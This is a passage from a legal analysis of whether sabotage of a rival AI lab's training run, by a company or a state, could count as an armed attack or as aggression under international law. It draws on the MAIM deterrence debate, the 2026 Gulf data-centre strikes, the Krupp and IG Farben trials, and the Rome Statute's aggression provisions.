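A company that acts alone cannot commit the first three breaches on the ladder, because those rules bind only states. However, some governments believe that a private group can commit an armed attack.

The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", without saying who the attacker must be. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council and NATO treated the United States as having a right to self-defence. Denmark, Germany, Italy, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States apply the same reasoning to cyber operations, and most of the Tallinn experts agreed.

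Brazil and the African Union disagree, saying that a state can use self-defence only if the attack is attributable to another state. The International Court of Justice suggested the same in 2004 and 2005. Brazil adds that a wider right would invite abuse because it is often difficult to work out who carried out a cyber operation. France takes a similar view but made an exception for Islamic State, which it called a "quasi-state", a description that does not fit an AI company.

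A government that accepts self-defence against private groups must still explain why it may use force on the territory of a state that did not attack it. The United States says it may do so if that state is *unwilling or unable* to stop the attack. In 2014 it told UN experts that the victim must first make a reasonable effort to get the host state's consent, and must direct its response only at the private attackers. France and Brazil reject the doctrine. In their view, a host state's failure to act may be unlawful but does not justify force against it.

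Suppose the company caused the fatal fire without telling anyone in Washington. The United States can stop a company in California by arresting its engineers and shutting down its servers, and China would first have to ask it to do so. If American officials refused while the company prepared another lethal attack, China would have a serious argument under the doctrine that Washington promotes. China could then perhaps disable the servers the company was using for the attack, but not an American power grid.

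### When the attack is already over

Self-defence must also be *necessary*, meaning that nothing short of force would stop or prevent the attack. Proportionality limits how much force the victim may use. The response can differ in kind from the attack, so answering a cyber operation with missiles is not automatically unlawful, but missiles would rarely be necessary against a company whose own government could use the police to stop it.

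Using force in response to a finished attack usually fails the test of necessity. If the lab discovers the corrupted run after the intruders have left, bombing the intruders' office will not save the run. Force used to punish is a *reprisal*, and the UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states have a duty to refrain from armed reprisals. To meet the necessity test, China would need convincing evidence that another armed attack was coming.

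How imminent an armed attack must be before a state can act in self-defence is disputed. The traditional standard comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a private steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The dispute was about private help from American territory, as it would be in the lone version of the scenario. As the host state, the United States wanted a strict rule.

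Australia and most of the Tallinn experts prefer a looser standard for cyberattacks, which can begin without warning. Under that standard, a state may act if the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. The African Union calls anticipatory self-defence controversial and favours a narrow reading of the Charter. None of these positions would let China use force merely because the company had attacked once and might do so again.

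China could also invoke the *plea of necessity*, a separate rule that excuses an otherwise unlawful act when a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest. Schmitt and Watts note that the plea can justify hacking back at private attackers even if their conduct is not attributable to any state. It could help China respond to an ongoing attack on its hospitals or power grid. If a spoiled training run ended weeks ago, the peril is no longer imminent, and one lab's product is probably not an essential interest of the state.

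### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states openly threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

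Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state built superintelligence and controlled it, its rivals might be at its mercy, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Fearing both outcomes, rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. Under the proposal, rivals' actions could escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage to Stuxnet.

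They believe this situation already exists, because AI projects are easy to disrupt, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to avoid fortifying their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

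Critics have raised several objections, most of which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, try to answer:

- *States cannot see enough.* Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that governments can follow a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous and that their inspections would reduce it.
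- *The threshold may come too late.* The main activity they want to deter is fully automated AI research. David Abecassis thinks it could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They expect months or years, and say that inspections could support earlier thresholds.
- *The threat may not deter.* Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push it towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection.
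- *The nuclear comparison is weak.* Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that retaliation would be less reliable than in the Cold War and attackers harder to identify. The reply is that MAIM relies on stopping a project early and not on retaliation, so it can work even if nobody knows who did it.

The answer about deterrence concedes a good deal by accepting that some states might race anyway. Deterrence could also become dangerously unstable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which defends deterrence with reservations, warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible, so that states would have only missiles to threaten each other with.

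The history of Natanz also gives the critics some support. Sabotage destroyed centrifuges there in 2009 or 2010 and again in 2021, but Iran kept enriching uranium, and to a higher purity after the second attack. Israel and the United States eventually resorted to bombing. This does not prove that the sabotage failed, since Iran might have moved faster without it, but it gives little reason to expect that states will stop at the lower steps of the ladder.

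### Deterrence and the existing law

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Existing law gives this argument little support. Corn and Jensen reached nearly the opposite conclusion about China's AI research. Even the looser test of imminence requires an attacker who is clearly committed to an armed attack, and a lab does not commit its government to one by training a powerful model.

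States have rejected a similar argument before. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor and said it was preventing Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger of superintelligence. That is possible, but many states would have to publicly accept such attacks, including attacks on their own companies.

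A treaty could change the law more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would authorise members to sabotage banned AI projects, seize chips and use military force. Members would agree not to treat such measures as aggression or as a justification for using force. This advance consent would give the measures a much better legal basis than MAIM has. The treaty could not bind countries that stayed out, so an armed strike on one of them would still need Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

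### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In early 2026, Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf with drones, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Some customers lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

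In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had again attacked Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) describes the claimed attack as a cruise missile strike. Iranian state television presents the attacks as retaliation for American and Israeli aggression (PressTV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026)).

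A missile strike is clearly a use of force, but it is harder to decide whether Iran had any right to strike Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Iran would have to show that those states had taken part in an armed attack on it, or that striking the sites was a necessary and proportionate defence against the United States. The presence of an American company's servers would not be enough. In a war, Iran would also have to show that each site was a military target.

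These attacks were part of a war already under way, and nothing public suggests that Iran wanted to stop a particular AI project. Still, the strikes undermine the deterrence proposal's assumption that governments would strike data centres only after milder measures had failed. They have also affected AI investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a very large data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease.

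### If a company acts first

The deterrence proposal assumes that governments decide when to sabotage a project. Suppose instead that an American AI company acted on its own and corrupted a Chinese lab's training run because it was convinced the lab was about to lose control of a superintelligent system. The company could not claim self-defence or take countermeasures under international law, because those rights belong to states. According to Schmitt and Watts, a government may authorise a company to carry out a countermeasure on its behalf, but no government has done so here.

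Chinese officials could also easily mistake the company's sabotage for a warning from Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues want each step on their ladder to have an agreed meaning, so that a rival government understands covert sabotage as a warning to slow down. Chinese officials might respond by sabotaging American labs, including ones that had nothing to do with the company's attack. American officials, who had sent no warning, could then see the Chinese response as the first move.

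A government can offer to stop its sabotage if its rival accepts inspections, but a company has no power to make that bargain. A company also profits when a competitor falls behind, so even a sincere claim that the Chinese project was dangerous would be hard to believe. The US government could reduce the danger by promptly telling China what had happened and arresting those responsible. If it kept quiet because it was pleased with the result, China would have good reason to treat the next attack as American policy.

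## The Krupp and IG Farben trials: aggression and company directors

Most violations of international law between states carry no criminal penalty, but leaders who plan or launch aggression can go to prison. After the Second World War, American prosecutors also charged the directors of Krupp and IG Farben, two of Germany's largest companies, with aggression. In 1948 the judges acquitted all of them of that charge but convicted most of them of other crimes. The judges' reasoning is still the best guide to whether the head of an AI company could be guilty of aggression.

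### The charges

Krupp made steel, guns and tanks. IG Farben, a chemical group, made synthetic fuel and rubber, which Germany needed because it had little oil and no natural rubber. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg had already tried the main Nazi leaders and found that Germany had waged aggressive wars. American judges then held twelve further trials, three of them against industrialists. According to an official comparison in the Legal Tools database, prosecutors alleged plunder and slave labour in all three, but charged *crimes against peace*, the name then used for aggression, only in the Krupp and Farben cases.

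Gustav Krupp, who had run the firm until 1943, was too ill to stand trial, and most of the twelve defendants in the Krupp case, including his son Alfried, had reached senior posts only shortly before the war or during it. Prosecutors therefore alleged a separate "Krupp conspiracy" that began in 1919, when Gustav decided to secretly preserve the firm's ability to make weapons despite the Treaty of Versailles.

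The judges rejected this theory on 5 April 1948, before the defence had answered it (Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Order of the Tribunal Acquitting the Defendants* (1948)). *Law Reports Vol 10*, a volume of war crimes cases, summarises Presiding Judge Anderson's opinion explaining his reasons. He thought Gustav's decision might have been a calculated business risk, since the firm later sold arms to other governments. More importantly, Krupp could not wage war independently of the German government. Anderson held that preparing for war was criminal only as part of a concrete plan by somebody able to start a war.

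### Knowledge of the plans

The Farben judges said the decisive question was whether the defendants knew of Hitler's plans for war. Hitler had revealed them to a few military and political leaders at secret meetings, the first in November 1937, and none of the 23 defendants had attended. The prosecution's strongest case was against Carl Krauch, who joined Hermann Göring's economic staff in 1936 and became the government's plenipotentiary for chemical production in 1938. But Krauch mostly gave technical advice. He spoke to Hitler only once, in 1944, and the judges found no evidence that anyone had told him about a planned war.

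Prosecutors argued that the defendants must have recognised the plans for aggression from the enormous scale of rearmament. The judges answered that a military expert might have drawn that conclusion, but the defendants knew the chemical industry. They did not know how far rearmament as a whole had gone or how strong Germany's neighbours were. Hitler was also signing non-aggression pacts at the time, and foreign statesmen had believed him.

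Paul Hebert, one of the Farben judges, voted to acquit but was uneasy about the result. He thought the directors had helped to arm Germany with "reckless disregard of the consequences", in circumstances that strongly suggested some of them knew what Hitler wanted (Mazal Library). But he felt bound by earlier acquittals, including those of the Krupp directors, so recklessness was not enough to convict. Anderson also required actual knowledge, which he accepted circumstantial evidence could prove, and an intention to help carry out the criminal plan.

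An AI company in the directed version of the scenario would find it harder to use Krauch's defence. The written order names the lab and describes what the engineers are to do to it, so they and their chief executive know the plan in detail. The defence would better suit a contractor that officials had asked only for tools, without saying what the tools were for.

### Leaders and followers

The prosecutors also charged the directors with *waging* aggressive war. Nobody in Germany could claim not to know about the war once it had begun, so the judges needed a second reason to acquit the directors of this charge.

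The Farben judges said that the directors had followed the country's leaders and had not made its policy. The judges could find no logical limit on who could be convicted if supplying the war was enough. The same reasoning would make criminals of private soldiers, farmers who grew more food for the army, and housewives who saved fat for munitions.

They also had a strong precedent in the International Military Tribunal's acquittal of Albert Speer, the minister who ran German arms production from 1942, on charges of planning and waging aggressive war. Anderson pointed out that Speer had supervised the industrialists. It would have been very odd to convict them for work that was not a crime for the man who directed it.

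Neither court exempted businessmen. The Krupp judges said that an industrialist could be guilty in other circumstances, and the Farben judges included people in the "industrial fields" among those who might be liable if they made policy. Judge Wilkins, one of the Krupp judges, thought the evidence against the absent Gustav Krupp was strong. He wanted proof that a defendant had "actually and substantially influenced the course of international events". He acquitted the men on trial with only "a very slight doubt" in their favour, largely because Gustav had kept the final say.

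In October 1948 another American court applied a similar test to 13 senior German commanders and acquitted them too. According to Papers Past's *Some German Generals Have Been Acquitted*, the court held that officers "below policy level" do not commit the crime by planning campaigns or fighting on orders. Engineers at an AI company are certainly below that level if field marshals were. A chief executive who carries out a government order would also be a follower, however much he or she knew.

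### Plunder, slave labour and the Röchling appeal

The directors were much more vulnerable to charges that did not depend on who had made national policy. Six days after Germany invaded Poland, Farben's Georg von Schnitzler asked the company's Berlin office to tell the economics ministry about four Polish dye factories that the army would soon capture. Farben offered to run three of them and later bought one, Boruta, which had belonged to the Polish state. The judges found that Farben had taken the initiative in most such cases.

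The judges in the IG Farben trial convicted 13 of the 23 managers of plunder, slave labour or both, and sentenced them to between 18 months and eight years in prison. The longest sentences went to those directly involved in building the company's factory at Auschwitz, Lindner writes in a history of the trial. In the Krupp case, the judges convicted 11 of the 12 defendants. They sentenced Alfried Krupp to 12 years for plunder and slave labour (*The Krupp Trial*, 1948) and confiscated his property, but the American authorities released him in 1951 and gave the property back.

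One industrialist, the Saar steel magnate Hermann Röchling, was convicted of aggression by a court in the French occupation zone, but the conviction was later overturned. The trial court accepted that he had neither known of the wars in advance nor helped to prepare them. But it held that after Germany had invaded one country after another, he could no longer have doubted that these were wars of aggression.

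According to Hebert's summary in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record, the French court thought Röchling had gone beyond the role of an industrialist. He had taken charge of seized steel plants in eastern France. He later ran a national body that managed iron production, and used his powers to make occupied countries produce for the German war effort. The court found that over three years he had contributed heavily to the continuation of the aggressive wars.

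In January 1949, an appeal court in Rastatt applied the stricter standard for leaders and reversed Röchling's conviction for aggression. It still found him guilty of plundering occupied territory, deporting and using prisoners of war, and encouraging their mistreatment (*Die Verantwortung von Hermann Röchling* (2020)). His sentence rose from seven years to ten. The reversal makes the first judgment a weak precedent, but that judgment's reasoning suggests that a company director would be in most danger after accepting public office and using public power, which made Röchling's position worse than an ordinary supplier's.

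### Aggression as an act of a state

The Nuremberg judges had no agreed definition of aggression. The UN adopted one in December 1974. Article 1 of UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution 3314 (Definition of Aggression)* (1974) defines it as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that is inconsistent with the UN Charter. Article 3 lists seven examples:

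- invading, occupying or annexing another state's territory
- bombarding that territory or using any weapons against it
- blockading ports or coasts
- attacking another state's armed forces or its sea and air fleets
- keeping troops in a country in breach of the terms on which it admitted them
- letting another state use one's territory to attack a third
- sending armed bands, groups, irregulars or mercenaries to carry out armed force as grave as the other examples, or being substantially involved in this

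The United Nations' *Definition of Aggression* states that its list of acts is not exhaustive, so cyber operations are not excluded just because the list omits them. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the UN Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. If US officials directed a cyber operation that burned down a data centre and killed people, China could argue that the United States had used a weapon against Chinese territory. China would still have to show that the attack was serious enough, because Article 2 of the Definition lets the Security Council disregard minor incidents.

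Spoiling the training run would not qualify as aggression even with a written order, because it almost certainly falls below the threshold for a use of force.

The last item on the list, Article 3(g), looks more promising for China because it deals with private fighters, but it describes a state sending armed men across a border, as Venezuela alleged in 2020. The AI company's engineers never leave California and carry no weapons. A court might stretch "armed bands" to cover a group whose software destroys machinery or kills people, but it would also have to decide that a state can "send" people who stay at home.

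The version in which officials tolerated the plan fits Article 3(g) even less well. Disagreement over that article nearly prevented a consensus. States settled the dispute by limiting the text to *sending* armed groups and leaving out proposals that covered organising and supporting them, according to the drafting history in the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*. China has some room to argue over the remaining words about "substantial involvement". But officials who only knew about the company's plan did not send anyone, and silence is hard to describe as substantial involvement. They may have breached a duty to stop the company, which is a different wrong.

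If the company acts alone, its attack is not aggression however much damage it does, because the legal definition requires an act of a state. Anderson's remark that Krupp could not wage war without the government is less true of a modern AI company, which might be able to black out a foreign city by itself. Some governments would let China use force in self-defence against such a company, even though nobody had committed aggression in the legal sense.

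### The crime under the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Its members added a definition of the crime of aggression, Article 8 *bis*, at a conference in Kampala in 2010. The article uses the 1974 list to define the state's act and adds two requirements for an individual to be guilty.

The first concerns the act, which must be a *manifest* violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. The members wanted to keep minor clashes and genuinely disputed uses of force out of the Court, and they agreed that none of the three factors is enough by itself. A fire that killed 20 people might be grave, but a court could easily find that its scale was too small.

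The second requirement is that the defendant be "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action, and have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the aggression. A chief executive normally controls only a company. Even if officials depend on the company's models and listen closely to its advice, they can still refuse to attack.

A government title would not necessarily change this. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. The rank gives them no control over American military policy, and the generals acquitted in 1948 had far more authority.

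Some scholars think the Kampala wording is narrower than the law the postwar courts applied. They argue that those courts asked whether a defendant could *shape or influence* policy, a test that an industrialist could meet without controlling the state. The Krupp and Farben judgments partly support this view, since neither court ruled out convicting a businessman of aggression.

*Responsibility of Private Individuals for Complicity in a War of Aggression* argues that even under the new definition, a court could convict anyone who played a decisive part in forming a state's policy to use armed force, including someone outside the government. Suppose a president let an AI company's chief executive choose the targets of a destructive cyber campaign and decide when it would begin. The executive would effectively be directing part of the state's military action, which would not be true of one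 who only lobbied for the campaign.

Scholars also disagree about whether the leadership requirement protects accomplices. *Non-State Accessories Will Not Be Immune from Prosecution for Aggression* (2017) argues that the requirement limits only who can be a principal, so a private military company's staff could still be guilty of helping. Graziano and Mei (2017) regretfully conclude the opposite, because Article 25(3) *bis* of the statute applies the requirement to every form of participation in aggression, including aiding. The text favours their reading, which would protect the AI company's engineers and most of its executives.

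### What the International Criminal Court can reach

The United States and China are not members of the ICC. The Court can still try their citizens for genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity committed on a member's territory, but it cannot try aggression committed by a non-member's citizens or on a non-member's territory. An American attack on a Chinese lab is excluded on both grounds. If the lab were in Germany, which is a member and has ratified the aggression amendments, the attackers' American nationality would still be enough to exclude it.

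The Security Council can remove these limits by referring a situation to the Court. The United States could veto a referral, as could China if the roles were reversed.

Not all members accept the Court's power over aggression either. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that by July 2025, 49 of the 125 members had ratified the Kampala amendments, and the Court had never investigated aggression.

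That month the members met in New York to review the rules. A group of states from several regions had proposed giving the Court the same reach over aggression as over its other crimes (Opinio Juris' *A Historic Chance Missed* (2025)). Under that proposal, leaders of a state that attacked a member could have been prosecuted even if their own country had never joined. American officials who ordered a destructive attack on a German lab, for example, would have risked prosecution.

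The proposal failed (Plachta's *ICC Assembly of States Parties Fails to Amend the Rome Statute* (2025)). GIPA's *Outcome of the Special Session* lists France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan among the states that blocked it, but GIPA had campaigned for the change, so its account is partisan. The members instead agreed by consensus to continue the review (ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025)). They plan to meet about it in 2027 and hold another special session in 2029.

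States can also create a new court. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a special tribunal for Russia's aggression, which the ICC cannot try because Russia is not a member. It too focuses on leaders, and dozens of governments are very unlikely to fund another tribunal over a spoiled training run.

### The prosecutor's policy on cyber operations

On 3 December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published a policy on crimes committed or assisted by digital means. According to ASIL, the policy covers aggression and holds that the Rome Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* calls the statute technology-neutral, so a leader could in principle commit aggression using software.

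The policy does not make it easier to prosecute the AI company. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* explains that the policy creates no new crimes and leaves ordinary hacking to national courts. The policy states the prosecutor's position, which does not bind the judges. No international court has yet convicted anyone of aggression by cyber means.

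### Who decides what to call it

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether an act of aggression has occurred. The decision needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council is unlikely to formally call either an aggressor, although a veto does not make the act lawful.

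No state can veto a General Assembly resolution. In March 2022, after Russia had blocked a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted in the Assembly to deplore Russia's "aggression". The vote carried great political weight but could not oblige Russia to do anything. The International Court of Justice can also rule on aggression between states if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The ICC makes its own finding when it tries an individual, and the Council's findings do not bind it.

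Even the Security Council has used the word "aggression" loosely. In January 1977, mercenaries led by the Frenchman Bob Denard flew into Benin and tried to overthrow its government. The Council condemned the "armed aggression" in a resolution that named no responsible state. The resolution expressed outrage and support for Benin, but it did not establish that any government had committed aggression under the 1974 definition.

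China can call the sabotage aggression without anyone's approval, and its foreign ministry already applies the word loosely to cyber operations. The accusation would help China justify sanctions at home and win sympathy abroad. It would also make the dispute sound like one between two countries, even if the company had acted alone. Using the word would not give China a right to take countermeasures or use force, because those rights depend on what happened and who was responsible.

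If Chinese leaders accused Washington of aggression, they might find it harder to settle for compensation and a few arrests. They would also be endorsing a definition of aggression broad enough to cover corrupting one company's data. American officials accuse Chinese state hackers of breaking into US power and water systems to prepare for sabotage, and Washington could apply the same definition to any Chinese operation that damaged an American network.
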